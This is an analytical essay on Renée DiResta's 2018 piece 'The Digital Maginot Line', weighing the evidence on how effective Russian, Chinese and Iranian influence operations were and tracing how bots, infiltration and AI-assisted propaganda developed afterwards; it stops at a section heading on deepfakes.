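# Renée DiResta's 2018 essay "The Digital Maginot Line"

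## What does the essay argue, and who read it?

*The Digital Maginot Line* is an essay of about 4,000 words by Renée DiResta, an American researcher who studies how propaganda and rumors spread online. Ribbonfarm, a blog for long essays, published it on 28 November 2018. The essay is about influence operations, which are organized campaigns to change what a population believes or does, often through accounts that hide who is behind them. DiResta argues that states, terrorists and ideological groups are already fighting what she calls an Information World War on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and that democracies have responded by defending against the tactics used in the 2016 US election. She compares those defenses to the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its German border before the Second World War and that the German army went around in 1940.

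DiResta came to the subject through vaccines. In a May 2018 interview, Frontline's *Renee DiResta*, she described how, after a measles outbreak at Disneyland, she called her congressman's office and agreed to help with a California bill to end vaccine opt-outs. Legislators' polls showed around 85 percent support for the bill in their districts, but the Twitter conversation about it was almost entirely hostile. She and the data scientist Gilad Lotan mapped the accounts involved and found, among other patterns, that 0.6 percent of the participants sent a quarter of the tweets. In late 2015, before she turned to Russia, she compared notes with Jonathon Morgan, a data scientist who had seen the same methods in the online campaigns of the Islamic State (ISIS).

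By November 2018 DiResta worked at New Knowledge, a company that analyzed online disinformation. She was also head of policy at the nonprofit Data for Democracy and a fellow of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Senate Intelligence Committee had asked New Knowledge to examine posts by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues published that analysis, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, on 17 December 2018, nineteen days after the essay.

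### The argument

"There is a war happening," DiResta begins. She argues that incidents such as hoaxes and harassment campaigns are connected, and that states and other institutions start or encourage a substantial share of them. Most people, in her account, see only the separate incidents and take them for disorder that amateurs produce on their own. She calls the conflict a warm war, more active than the "shadowboxing" of a cold war but short of open, declared fighting. She adds that the years between the two world wars were perhaps another warm war, and uses the comparison to introduce France's Maginot Line forts.

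DiResta describes three kinds of combatant. State-sponsored trolls work for rulers, often through military or intelligence services. Some meddle at home, as she says Rodrigo Duterte's did in the Philippines, using bots (accounts that post or amplify automatically) and sockpuppets (false personas that people run by hand). Others target other countries, as in the 2016 US election. In Myanmar, she writes, military teams incited a genocide. Terrorist groups such as ISIS build a public brand, find receptive people and move them into encrypted chats. The third kind is ideologically motivated provocateurs, whom she calls "shitposters" and who do damage for laughs. They include conspiracy believers, who grew from message-board chatter into leaderless cults with the help of the platforms' algorithms.

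These people share no command or aim, and DiResta compares their conflict to Hobbes's war of all against all. They do share tools that cost almost nothing and a contempt for the platforms' rules, which they denounce as censorship. "World war" therefore mostly describes how and where they fight. The term is useful in that sense, because someone who has studied anti-vaccine groups will recognize what ISIS recruiters are doing, as DiResta did. It is much less useful for understanding who is fighting whom or how such a war could end.

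DiResta argues that information war is fought over public opinion. Earlier wars were about land, regimes, religion or wealth, and she thinks information war is about territory too, except that "the human mind is the territory." In her view, a combatant who wins enough minds can influence culture, policy and politics. Ordinary users are already on the battlefield, even though they think of Facebook as a public square with a bit of a pollution problem. She writes, "If you aren't a combatant, you are the territory." Much of the essay's urgency depends on its claim that influence operations "can, and do, impact public opinion." DiResta gives the leaked emails of 2016 as an example but doesn't measure their effect.

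DiResta argues that attackers turned to the public for economic reasons. Governments had expected cyberwar to mean attacks on power grids and computer networks, and they hired and built accordingly. Breaking into such systems takes time and money, and the victim will see it as plainly hostile. DiResta thinks this produced a détente over infrastructure and pushed the active conflict onto social media, much as nuclear deterrence in the Cold War left the superpowers fighting through proxies. An influence campaign costs little to run, and attackers lose little if it fails. The United States had no comparable plan against one, and its most technically capable agencies stayed away from the problem because they worried about entangling real US citizens. In 2014 the IRA spread a hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant, and DiResta warns that a more sophisticated version in a tenser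 country could provoke a real armed response.

The "digital Maginot line" of the title is a defense built against the last campaign's tactics. It blocks one route, and the attacker easily takes another. Deterrence, by contrast, imposes consequences on attackers, who may then decide to leave the target alone. DiResta's main example of such a line is a California law that forbids bot makers to misrepresent themselves. She argues that by the time legislators passed it, Twitter's own changes had made bots much less useful and skilled operators had moved on to personas run by people, which the law did not cover.

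The essay distinguishes too sharply between rules that stop attackers and rules they can get around, because getting around a rule always takes some effort. DiResta concedes that the platforms' new security checks add "small amounts of friction." Whether a rule counts as a Maginot line therefore depends on how much friction it adds and how many attackers that discourages, and the essay gives no figures for either.

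### The playbook of 2014–2016

DiResta's fullest example is the method she says operators used between 2014 and 2016. They first picked a narrative that served a long-running story and was tied to current news. Then they made content for it, such as a full blog post, a video or a quick visual meme, and posted it on platforms with tools that help people discover and share things.

Next they activated their accounts. Disposable ones pushed up the counts of likes and shares to make the message look popular, which can take only a few accounts, as the California vaccine hashtag showed. Other accounts were sockpuppets with detailed life stories. Their operators spent a long time building an audience and befriending sympathetic influencers and journalists to get a message into the press. DiResta notes that an Israeli company, Psy Group, marketed these services to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

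The IRA's Twitter operation alone comprised 3,841 accounts and about 10.4 million tweets, roughly 6 million of them original. DiResta and colleagues found that, besides the automation that press coverage had focused on, the agency used human-operated personas, which talked with famous and ordinary users, created polls and played hashtag games. The essay presents sockpuppets as the coming danger, but the IRA was already using them in the earlier campaign, as DiResta acknowledges in describing the playbook.

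If the message caught on, real people who agreed with it passed it along, and the operators had less to do. Enough activity could trigger a trending algorithm, which finds topics with a burst of discussion and shows them to a much larger audience. DiResta told Frontline that this was relatively easy to do on both Facebook and Twitter because there was no editorial oversight. Mainstream reporters then picked the topic up from the trending list, and their coverage reached millions more people. If the story was false, a correction might follow, but DiResta thought it made no difference because "no one will pay attention to it." The platform might also shut down some of the bots, but the operators would replace them.

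Several of these steps are conditional. The playbook persuasively explains how a small group could reach a national audience, but not how often campaigns did so or how the audience responded to the message. The Senate material could not settle that either, because the platforms had left out users' comments and any record of how people came to follow the IRA's accounts. In California, the bill became law despite opposition from very active accounts. DiResta thinks this was partly because she and others could show legislators that the hashtag did not represent majority opinion.

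By late 2018 some of these tactics no longer worked. Twitter gave low-quality accounts less weight, and Facebook had removed its trending news feature. DiResta complains that lawmakers kept targeting those tactics anyway.

### Security theater and the remedies

DiResta calls many of the platforms' own measures "digital security theater" and likens them to airport screening by the Transportation Security Administration. Her example is a platform that responds to incitement to genocide by improving its tools for reporting abuse. Nobody reports the incitement in a closed group whose members welcome it, but the company can point to the new tools and deny complicity. She argues that platforms have little incentive to take on skilled offenders when they can publish figures on the mediocre ones they caught.

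One paragraph warns that better AI will soon change the tactics again, and a longer passage discusses free speech as a weakness that attackers exploit. The rest of the essay is about who should do what.

DiResta wants the government to have deterrence strong enough to make interference in American democracy "an unquestionably bad idea." She also wants it to adopt a defense doctrine that covers influence operations, develop a strategy across all agencies that would hold up against any new adversary or technology, and share threat intelligence with technology companies. She argues that regulators should give up quick wins like the bot law and work on making platforms pursue the worst offenders. She thinks the platforms bear much of the short-term responsibility because they can see what happens on their own services and can act quickly when they choose to. They should work out how each type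 of combatant will abuse a new feature and build detection of those tactics into their technology, while protecting the rights of real users.

DiResta gives little detail about these proposals. She does not say what penalty would deter Russia or which agency would lead. Deterrence also suits only some of the combatants she describes. A government can threaten another government with sanctions, but a cult of conspiracy believers has no leader to threaten, and many of its members may be citizens saying what they think.

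### The real Maginot Line

The essay's historical comparison is shaky. DiResta writes that the Line was meant to halt an invasion and give early warning, that experts thought the Ardennes forest at its end was impenetrable, and that Germany sent a million men and 1,500 tanks through the forest while a small decoy force faced the forts. Going to such trouble to avoid the Line shows that Germany considered it more than the "minor speed bump" the essay calls it. French planners wanted the Line to hold the German border with relatively few troops, so that their best forces could advance into Belgium and meet the main attack there. The forts largely served that purpose. The Ardennes attack succeeded because weak French divisions defended the river Meuse around Sedan, where the forest ends, and because the Germans crossed the river on the fourth day of the campaign, sooner than the French command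 had thought possible. "Blitzkrieg" was also not the finished doctrine that the essay describes. The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the campaign was a gamble, that field commanders improvised much of its success, and that the idea of a ready-made Blitzkrieg strategy came afterwards. The metaphor still works, but with a different lesson. A fixed defense can do its job and still be part of a losing plan if there is too little behind it. Applied to 2018, this would mean that Twitter's measures against bots were worth keeping, and that the problem was the lack of any defense against attackers who went around them.

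### Readers

The essay drew 69 comments on Ribbonfarm, several of which questioned its assumptions. Marcelo Rinesi, the first to reply, thought it very good but objected that the party then in control of the White House had in effect allied itself with the attackers and so had no interest in the deterrence DiResta was asking for. DiResta treats the government as a defender throughout, which makes this objection hard to answer from within the essay. Hal Morris, who admired DiResta's work, suspected that the war metaphor was part of the problem.

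Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, posted a link to the essay on the day of publication, with one quoted sentence and no comment. A day later, a user of the community weblog MetaFilter started a thread about it, titled *They could go straight for the people, easily and cheaply* (2018). One member, JamesBay, doubted that states were necessarily the driving force and described false news as a business in which someone finds a crazy story that people want to share, builds a website around it and collects the advertising money. DiResta mentions only in passing that information warfare can turn a profit.

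By 3 December, the advertising trade publication MediaPost had run a column about the essay, Steven Rosenbaum's *Information Warfare Comes Home*. The column called the essay a 7,000-word article, nearly double its real length, and presented the 2014–2016 playbook as the way this warfare works now, whereas DiResta had described it as the method of the last war. When a reader replied that bots were "the key weapon," Rosenbaum agreed, although the essay says they were by then "of increasingly minimal value."

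The argument also reached Congress. The conclusion of the report by DiResta and colleagues repeats passages of the essay almost word for word, including the complaint that Americans debate whether bots have a right to free speech and worry about "the privacy of fake people." Kevin Roose drew on both texts in *Social Media's Forever War*, a New York Times column that came out with the Senate reports. Roose credited DiResta with the term Information World War and called the 2016 election the Pearl Harbor of the social media age. Roose first wrote that the election had opened "a new era of perpetual conflict"; about four hours later, the column read "an era of extended conflict." Roose also raised a problem that DiResta passes over quickly, which is that a company that earns its money around the world is an uncertain partner in one country's defense. Fewer than 10 percent of Facebook's users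 were American.

The podcast host Sam Harris interviewed DiResta about the IRA in January 2019 for *The Information War* (2019), a sign that her work in general was getting attention. David Perell, host of the North Star Podcast, says in the notes to his August episode *Renée DiResta* (2019) that he discovered her through the essay. The episode ends with a discussion of it.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2022) called the essay "haunting" in an article for The Atlantic, *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*. He quoted the essay's sentence about an Information World War just after a warning that the language model GPT-3 would make disinformation limitless. The sentence is not about AI, and Haidt took the warning from a different DiResta essay, published in 2020, but a reader could easily assume that both came from the same essay. DiResta seems to rank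 the 2018 essay below her other work from the same period, since her website's list of selected essays and papers, under *Writing*, includes the Senate report but not the essay.

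## Do influence campaigns have the power the essay gives them?

DiResta attributes a great deal of power to influence operations. In the Ribbonfarm essay, she writes that they "can, and do, impact public opinion" and that there is "reasonable suspicion" that information combatants succeeded with Brexit, Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

For a campaign to have the power the essay describes, someone has to run it, people have to see it, and it has to change what they believe or how they vote. Nobody seriously doubts that the campaigns exist. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the IRA, boasted about it: "We interfered, we are interfering, and we will interfere." There is much less evidence about who saw the campaigns, and even less about whether they changed anyone's mind.

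### What Americans saw in 2016

The most detailed measurement comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They studied 1,496 American Twitter users who had agreed to share their account names. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016, just before the November election, and again afterwards to ask how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion tweets, everything posted over eight months by the accounts these users followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign campaigns.

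IRA posts appeared in the timelines of 63 percent of the sample, which would mean about 32 million Americans. But 1 percent of respondents received 70 percent of the posts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, an average timeline contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent received none. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents, so much of the material went to people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of the IRA posts arrived because ordinary users had retweeted them, much as DiResta's playbook describes.

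Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views at the start and end of the campaign on eight issues, such as the border wall, and on how far apart the candidates seemed. Changes in views did not differ meaningfully between people who had received more IRA posts and those who had received fewer. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual conventions. Their best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

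They compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly call the closest state he won. He won Michigan by only 0.23 points, but their conclusion still holds. At the top of the interval, about 0.78 percent of Twitter users would have moved from Clinton to Trump. Twitter users were 21 percent of American adults, so if the posts affected nobody else and the effect was even across the country, the gap between the candidates would have moved by about a third of a point. That would have been enough to decide Michigan, but less than half of what Pennsylvania or Wisconsin required, and Clinton needed all three. The IRA's tweets are therefore very unlikely to have decided the election.

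The study is limited because the researchers could see what reached a user's timeline but not what the user read, and nobody assigned the posts at random. It also covers only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen IRA content. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, argues that Twitter was a poor guide to the other platforms. In her account, the IRA used whatever hashtag was popular on Twitter, but on Facebook and Instagram it built lasting groups around shared identities and then pushed their members toward cynicism or confrontation. Her objection is fair, but neither it nor the Senate's data shows that the Facebook groups changed votes.

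The hacked emails are more likely than the trolls' posts to have had a large effect. Russian military intelligence stole them from Democratic officials and passed them to the press through invented personas. The first emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, came out on the same afternoon as the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump bragged about groping women. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks changed news coverage and even the questions in the presidential debates, and that they probably helped Trump win. The change in coverage is easy to document, but the effect on votes is an inference, since there is no 2016 campaign without the leaks to compare it with. It is still more plausible that the leaks changed votes than that the trolls did, because the leaks reached people through the news organizations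 that already dominated their timelines.

### Brexit

The essay's suspicion about Brexit is much weaker. The main British inquiry is the *Russia Report*, published in July 2020 by the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies for Parliament. The committee cited earlier studies of pro-Brexit stories on Russian state media and of trolls on Twitter. It did not try to measure their effect, which it thought would be "difficult – if not impossible – to assess." MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, at first sent six lines when the committee asked it for written evidence. The committee wanted the agencies to produce a proper assessment, as American agencies had done within two months of the 2016 election.

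The government refused to carry out a retrospective assessment, which it considered unnecessary. It said it had "seen no evidence of successful interference," PoliticsHome reported. But the committee had already observed that officials appeared not to have "seen or sought" such evidence, so the government's statement is very weak evidence of what happened.

Three former members of Parliament took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights. The court found shortcomings in Britain's initial response but no violation of the right to free elections (*Judgment concerning the United Kingdom*, 2025). It also thought the impact of interference was "difficult to assess accurately" (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda, *European Court of Human Rights dismisses lawsuit pushing UK to look into Russian influence on Brexit*, 2025). The court later declined to send the case to its Grand Chamber (De Naeyer,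 *The Bradshaw Show*, 2026).

In October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on a podcast that he had asked on taking office whether Russia had interfered in the Brexit referendum, and had received "the clear answer that yes, there was." A day later Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said that the Russians had tried and failed (Self, 2026, *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says*). Downing Street told reporters that Burnham does not think the interference affected the result either (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Andy Burnham Says Brexit Result Was Legitimate Despite Russian Interference*). The British government now says openly that there was a campaign, but unless it has an unpublished assessment, it has no better grounds for being confident that the campaign failed than DiResta has for suspecting that it worked.

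The day after the essay appeared, a reader named David Webb commented that the Brexit result had surprised the British elite because they had not expected so many working-class voters to turn out, and that they had been looking for excuses ever since. He saw no evidence that online techniques had moved votes. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so a campaign would have had to change some 635,000 people's votes to reverse the result, and nothing in the American data suggests that trolls could do that.

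### Myanmar

The strongest case for the essay is Myanmar, where DiResta blames military teams for inciting a genocide. Six weeks before the essay appeared, Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that as many as 700 people worked on the military's Facebook operation. They set up pages about pop stars and other celebrities, built large audiences, and then used the pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 they warned both Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack.

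The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook was a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where for most users it was the internet. The mission called for the prosecution of the country's top generals for genocide. But it did not say how much of the violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

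That caution matters because the army that ran the pages also burned the villages, and soldiers acting on orders did not need a Facebook post to persuade them. The propaganda may have had more effect on civilians, by leading them to join in or ignore the violence. Discrimination against the Rohingya was also decades old. Even so, Myanmar shows that an influence operation can be part of an atrocity, which is a far worse outcome than anything linked to the IRA. But the conditions in Myanmar were unusual. The military was campaigning against a minority in its own country, on the one platform that nearly everyone used, and a foreign government trying to influence Americans has none of those advantages.

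### Effort and impact

DiResta later produced some of the best evidence that foreign campaigns often fail. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six fake networks that had commented on the US midterm elections, three with technical links to China and three to Iran. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 percent) had received no likes.

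The figure slightly exaggerates the failure. One account in a China-linked network was retweeting other people more than 300 times a day, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author. Likes also don't measure the kind of infiltration the essay warned about. One Iran-linked persona, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group and had only 2,244 Twitter followers. Yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement, the Senate candidate John Fetterman's account thanked it for its support, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. What seems to have been the same operation also helped moderate a political forum on Reddit.

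A few accounts did find a large audience. Another Iran-linked network had 16 accounts and 3.5 percent of the tweets but collected about 1.36 million likes. Its most successful persona, "Alicia Smith," had 24,319 followers and posted jokes about Trump and praise for Ukraine's president. These posts went to liberals who already agreed with them, and it is hard to see what Iran gained.

By 2026 DiResta was cautioning that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." She wrote this in a newsletter, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, after X (formerly Twitter) announced that it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including the cost of data centers. Politicians soon blamed opposition to data centers on all 200,000. DiResta replied that Americans' worries about electricity prices were real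 and that China was exploiting them. A Clemson University researcher who reconstructed part of the network found that it had almost no audience.

DiResta's view on whether propaganda can work at all has changed only in emphasis. In 2025 she still wrote that memes and repetition "can and do have impact in shaping public opinion," nearly the same words as in 2018, although she also said that propaganda does not inject beliefs like a needle. Her caution was not entirely new. She points out that the 2018 Senate reports did not claim that Russia had swung the election.

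However, DiResta has changed her view of what a reader may conclude from the existence of a campaign. In the 2018 essay she went from the fact that combatants targeted Brexit to a suspicion that they succeeded, an inference her later rule forbids. She has also become much more careful about apparently spontaneous anger. The essay says that influence operations exploit existing divisions, but it opens by warning readers that institutions are behind much of the chaos. In 2026 she warned readers not to dismiss real opposition as foreign, a mistake she says some on the left made about "Russian bots" after 2016.

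### Is it a war?

Several readers in 2018 objected that the essay left Western states off its list of combatants. A commenter called Milos wrote that these states had used Twitter in the same way during the Arab Spring, and Jiaoning Bu wrote that the United States had interfered in other countries' elections for most of the past 60 years. Bu largely agreed with DiResta but saw no argument that the past had been better. The omission is a weakness, because "world war" suggests that the reader's own side is only defending itself. DiResta's research group at Stanford later helped to fill the gap. *Unheard Voice* (2022), its report with the company Graphika, described covert accounts that had promoted Western interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for years. These accounts did badly too, with most posts getting no more than a handful of likes or retweets.

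Hal Morris had a different worry about the metaphor, arguing that some political movements want conflict to get worse, so anyone who agrees to fight an ideological battle has probably already lost. Another reader, Amin, was alarmed that DiResta calls an unguarded commitment to free speech "a sucker position" in wartime, and predicted that any permanent agency set up to fight influence operations would end up serving a political faction. The metaphor also encourages the error DiResta now warns against, because an enemy who has crossed the border in a war has already done harm, while a fake account that nobody reads has not.

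The political scientist Thomas Rid has made the fullest case against inflating the threat. His 2024 Foreign Affairs article, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, examines leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor that ran a campaign of counterfeit news sites. Rid found that the contractor exaggerated its success to its funders in Moscow and that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. Officials still reinforce the contractor's claims of success. When Doughty called Russian activity "information warfare" in 2026, he cited £1.5 billion a year in Russian spending, which measures effort rather than effect.

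The best defense of the essay is that a campaign can do harm without persuading many people directly. It can leak documents that reporters cannot ignore, or make citizens doubt that an election was fair. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's greatest achievement may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, and that the resulting mistrust may have made some of them more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

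This supports the essay's concern but not its explanation. If the damage comes mainly from the reaction, journalists and politicians have more control over it than the operators do, and an essay announcing a world war adds to the problem. Staying silent also has drawbacks. Burnham said he wanted the Brexit interference on the record so that French and German voters would recognize similar interference at home. A few weeks earlier, when Burnham announced a center to counter such campaigns, Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called foreign bots an "excuse" to restrict speech.

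### Propaganda from home

DiResta now considers the main source of propaganda to be domestic. Her book *Invisible Rulers* (2024) is about influencers, algorithms and crowds, and begins with the California vaccine fight. In *The online misinformation epidemic, with Renée DiResta* (Kabaservice 2024), she recalled warning the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about the anti-vaccine movement and hearing that these were "just some people online." Her shift toward domestic propagandists is therefore partly a return to the subject she started with, the anti-vaccine movement.

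Her account of how propaganda works has changed too. In the essay, she described winning over minds as if they were territory to capture. In *The machinery of modern propaganda*, a 2025 interview with Molloy, she drew on the French philosopher Jacques Ellul to argue that propaganda works best when it invites people to take part. Someone sees a rumor, reposts it to friends who trust them, and becomes more committed to it because they have taken a side in public. This account fits the evidence better than the essay's because it doesn't require strangers' posts to convert anyone.

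In her newsletters from late 2025, DiResta traces how rumors spread from ordinary users to the government. In December, after a shooting at Brown University, a mob on X falsely accused a student of mass murder. DiResta used the case to describe a "fusion of the rumor mill and the propaganda machine," in which political elites pick up online claims and give them credibility. Two weeks later she wrote about a viral video on Somali-run daycares that had led to federal action. Foreigners still appear in these pieces, but often as imitators. When X began to show where accounts were based, several loud "MAGA patriots" turned out to be in India, Pakistan or Nigeria. X pays popular accounts, so many of them are more likely to be posting for money than on a government's orders.

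So the essay was partly right that institutions are behind much of the apparent chaos, but in these later examples they are often American ones. This supports Marcelo Rinesi's 2018 complaint that the essay wrongly treated the US government as a defender. The effects are also easier to see than in 2016, because officials act in public. These effects may not involve public opinion at all, since a video can change policy if it persuades a few people in power or merely suits them.

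## Was the essay right about bots, deepfakes and AI persuasion?

Some passages in the essay that now read like predictions described what was already happening in 2018. DiResta wrote that Twitter's changes had "already largely relegated automated bots to the tactical dustbin" and that combatants were "now focusing on infiltration rather than automation." By infiltration she meant getting real people who already hold a view to spread material that supports it, without realizing whom they are helping. She expected foreign intelligence services to try harder to befriend American influencers through sockpuppets.

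DiResta's forecast about AI takes up one paragraph. She predicted that "better AI will rewrite the playbook yet again" and that deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings of things that did not happen, would make people stop trusting their own eyes. That would help anyone who wanted to pass off a fake or discredit the truth. Disputes over what was authentic would take over the news. The public would become chronically skeptical and more polarized, and would trust only its own side's "thought oligarchs," authority figures who speak to either the right or the left.

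The paragraph doesn't mention machine-written text or chatbots. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the language model that first made automated propaganda a common worry, in February 2019, less than three months after the essay. DiResta took up the subject in The Atlantic in 2020. She pointed out that propaganda had always needed people to write it, and that by 2016 China's paid commenters were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report she wrote with Josh Goldstein and others, examined how models might take over that work. Its open questions included whether models would learn to produce long persuasive arguments and whether propagandists would build their own models or use general ones.

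### Bots

Operators still build bot networks. In *A New Brood* (February 2026), Murray, Linvill and Warren described a network of X accounts that claimed to be from Australia, the United States or the Philippines and posted AI-generated commentary on each country's politics. They thought it very likely that the network came from China and that a language model was helping to run it. The 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X announced in August are further evidence that such networks are still being built.

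Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill looked for the 200 or so accounts that had posted about data centers. Stan (2026) explains in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction," an obscure hashtag visible in X's own screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and he identified at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. By 1 September, X's announcement had 3.2 million views, which means far more people had heard about the posts than had seen them. However, a search for one hashtag misses posts that used others, and it doesn't show what the rest of the 200,000 accounts were doing.

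Some artificial accounts have done better. *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a New York Times story by Tiffany Hsu that The Star reprinted, reported at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Trump and attacked the "radical left." Trump reposted content from at least one of them, a platinum blond avatar making unfounded claims about California's governor. The operation was still crude, and Hsu found videos with the same ungrammatical caption, "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!" The accounts also may not be bots, since a person may be choosing and posting the AI-generated videos.

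DiResta was right that automation alone rarely wins an audience, but she underestimated how long it would remain attractive. She reasoned that spammy accounts were no longer "a good use of resources," but language models later made them much cheaper to run. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. The site published much more, and *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that readers found the articles no less credible or persuasive. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found the same pattern across several campaigns. Researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but it had mostly made them faster and larger.

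AI may yet give bots the social skills they lacked in 2018. Some researchers forecast "swarms" of AI agents that would remember earlier conversations, coordinate with one another and adapt to their audience without a person directing each post. Such a swarm could do the slow work of infiltration that DiResta thought required human operators, and her distinction between automation and infiltration would no longer hold. This is still a forecast of what the technology makes possible, and none of the networks above came close to it.

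### Infiltration

The essay's claim about infiltration has held up better. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known conservative commentators. The commentators said they had not known where the money came from. DiResta described something close to this, although the Russians infiltrated by paying for content and did not need elaborate sockpuppets on social media.

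The Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516 shows what infiltration can achieve. Its operators invent stories, post them online and use influencers, as a marketing company would, to spread them in communities that want to believe them. Several of the stories accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of buying luxuries such as a villa in Egypt or a Bugatti. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren explain how they measured the results. They picked 11 stories that contained a word nobody had used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier," and counted the posts on X that used it together with his name. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8 percent of all conversation about him.

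That is a much larger effect than anything the bot networks achieved, but the measurement has limits. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, and those are probably the ones that spread best. A keyword count also includes people who were mocking or debunking a story. And it measures only what people talked about, though Linvill thinks that is all the Russians were after. He argues that getting people to talk about a story can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may mistake a loud conversation for public opinion.

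A newer method uses real people who know they are taking part. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues call it "cyborg propaganda" in *Puppets or partners?* (2026). An organizer sends volunteers an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. An AI system rewrites the message in each volunteer's usual style, and the volunteers post the results under their own names. Readers see thousands of differently worded opinions from real citizens, with no sign that they came from one organizer. An older campaign of this kind was recognizable because its posts repeated the same text.

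Kunst and colleagues show that the tools exist. A platform called LogiVote, which writes unique comments for supporters to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. But their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure whether such posts reach or persuade anyone, and some of its evidence comes from companies' advertising. It is also debatable whether the practice is an attack. Volunteers have always repeated their party's talking points, and Kunst and colleagues take seriously the argument that ordinary people could use these tools to gain some of the influence that elites already have. DiResta's essay doesn't cover this case, because she assumes that the real people in an operation are being fooled. Here the volunteers have agreed to help, and the people being fooled are their audience, who think the volunteers are speaking independently.

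### The data center campaign

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) gives the best view of how a covert campaign uses AI. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts it called "Data Center Bandwagon." It judged that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, asked for answers in English and Chinese, and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China.

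For American readers, they asked for short comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply. Fake accounts then posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories. The hashtags included the one Linvill later searched for, and DiResta thinks X's 200 accounts were at least partly the same network. The complaint had some basis, because the auction had cleared at its maximum permitted price, as Stan notes.

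The team also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The team invented Chinese immigrants in the United States who were to urge a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American failures. It also used ChatGPT for office work, such as writing code to automate logins, cleaning up lists of usernames and polishing reports.

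One of those reports, about Facebook, reads almost like a summary of the essay's section on sockpuppets. It recommended creating believable personas with everyday lives, establishing them with lifestyle content, having them interact so that the activity looked natural, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts. Yet OpenAI found no evidence that the data center material had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts. The accounts that Linvill recovered had not lasted long enough to become established. AI had saved the team a lot of writing, but it had not given them the followers or reputation that their own plan required.

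OpenAI is not a neutral observer of a campaign against data centers, although it had little reason to understate the campaign's reach. A more serious limit is that an AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasizes Chinese models run on the operators' own machines, where no outside company can monitor them. The campaigns that companies have caught also tend not to use the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and many other kinds of misuse, and only one of its cases, which concerned illicit copying, involved the company's most capable class of models. The poor results so far are therefore weak evidence about what a skilled team with a better model could do.

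DiResta herself is similarly cautious, though in 2018 she compared AI's potential to Blitzkrieg. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of Russia's Sputnik Moldova who used it to mass-produce articles. According to the article's summary, AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

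### Deepfakes and doubt

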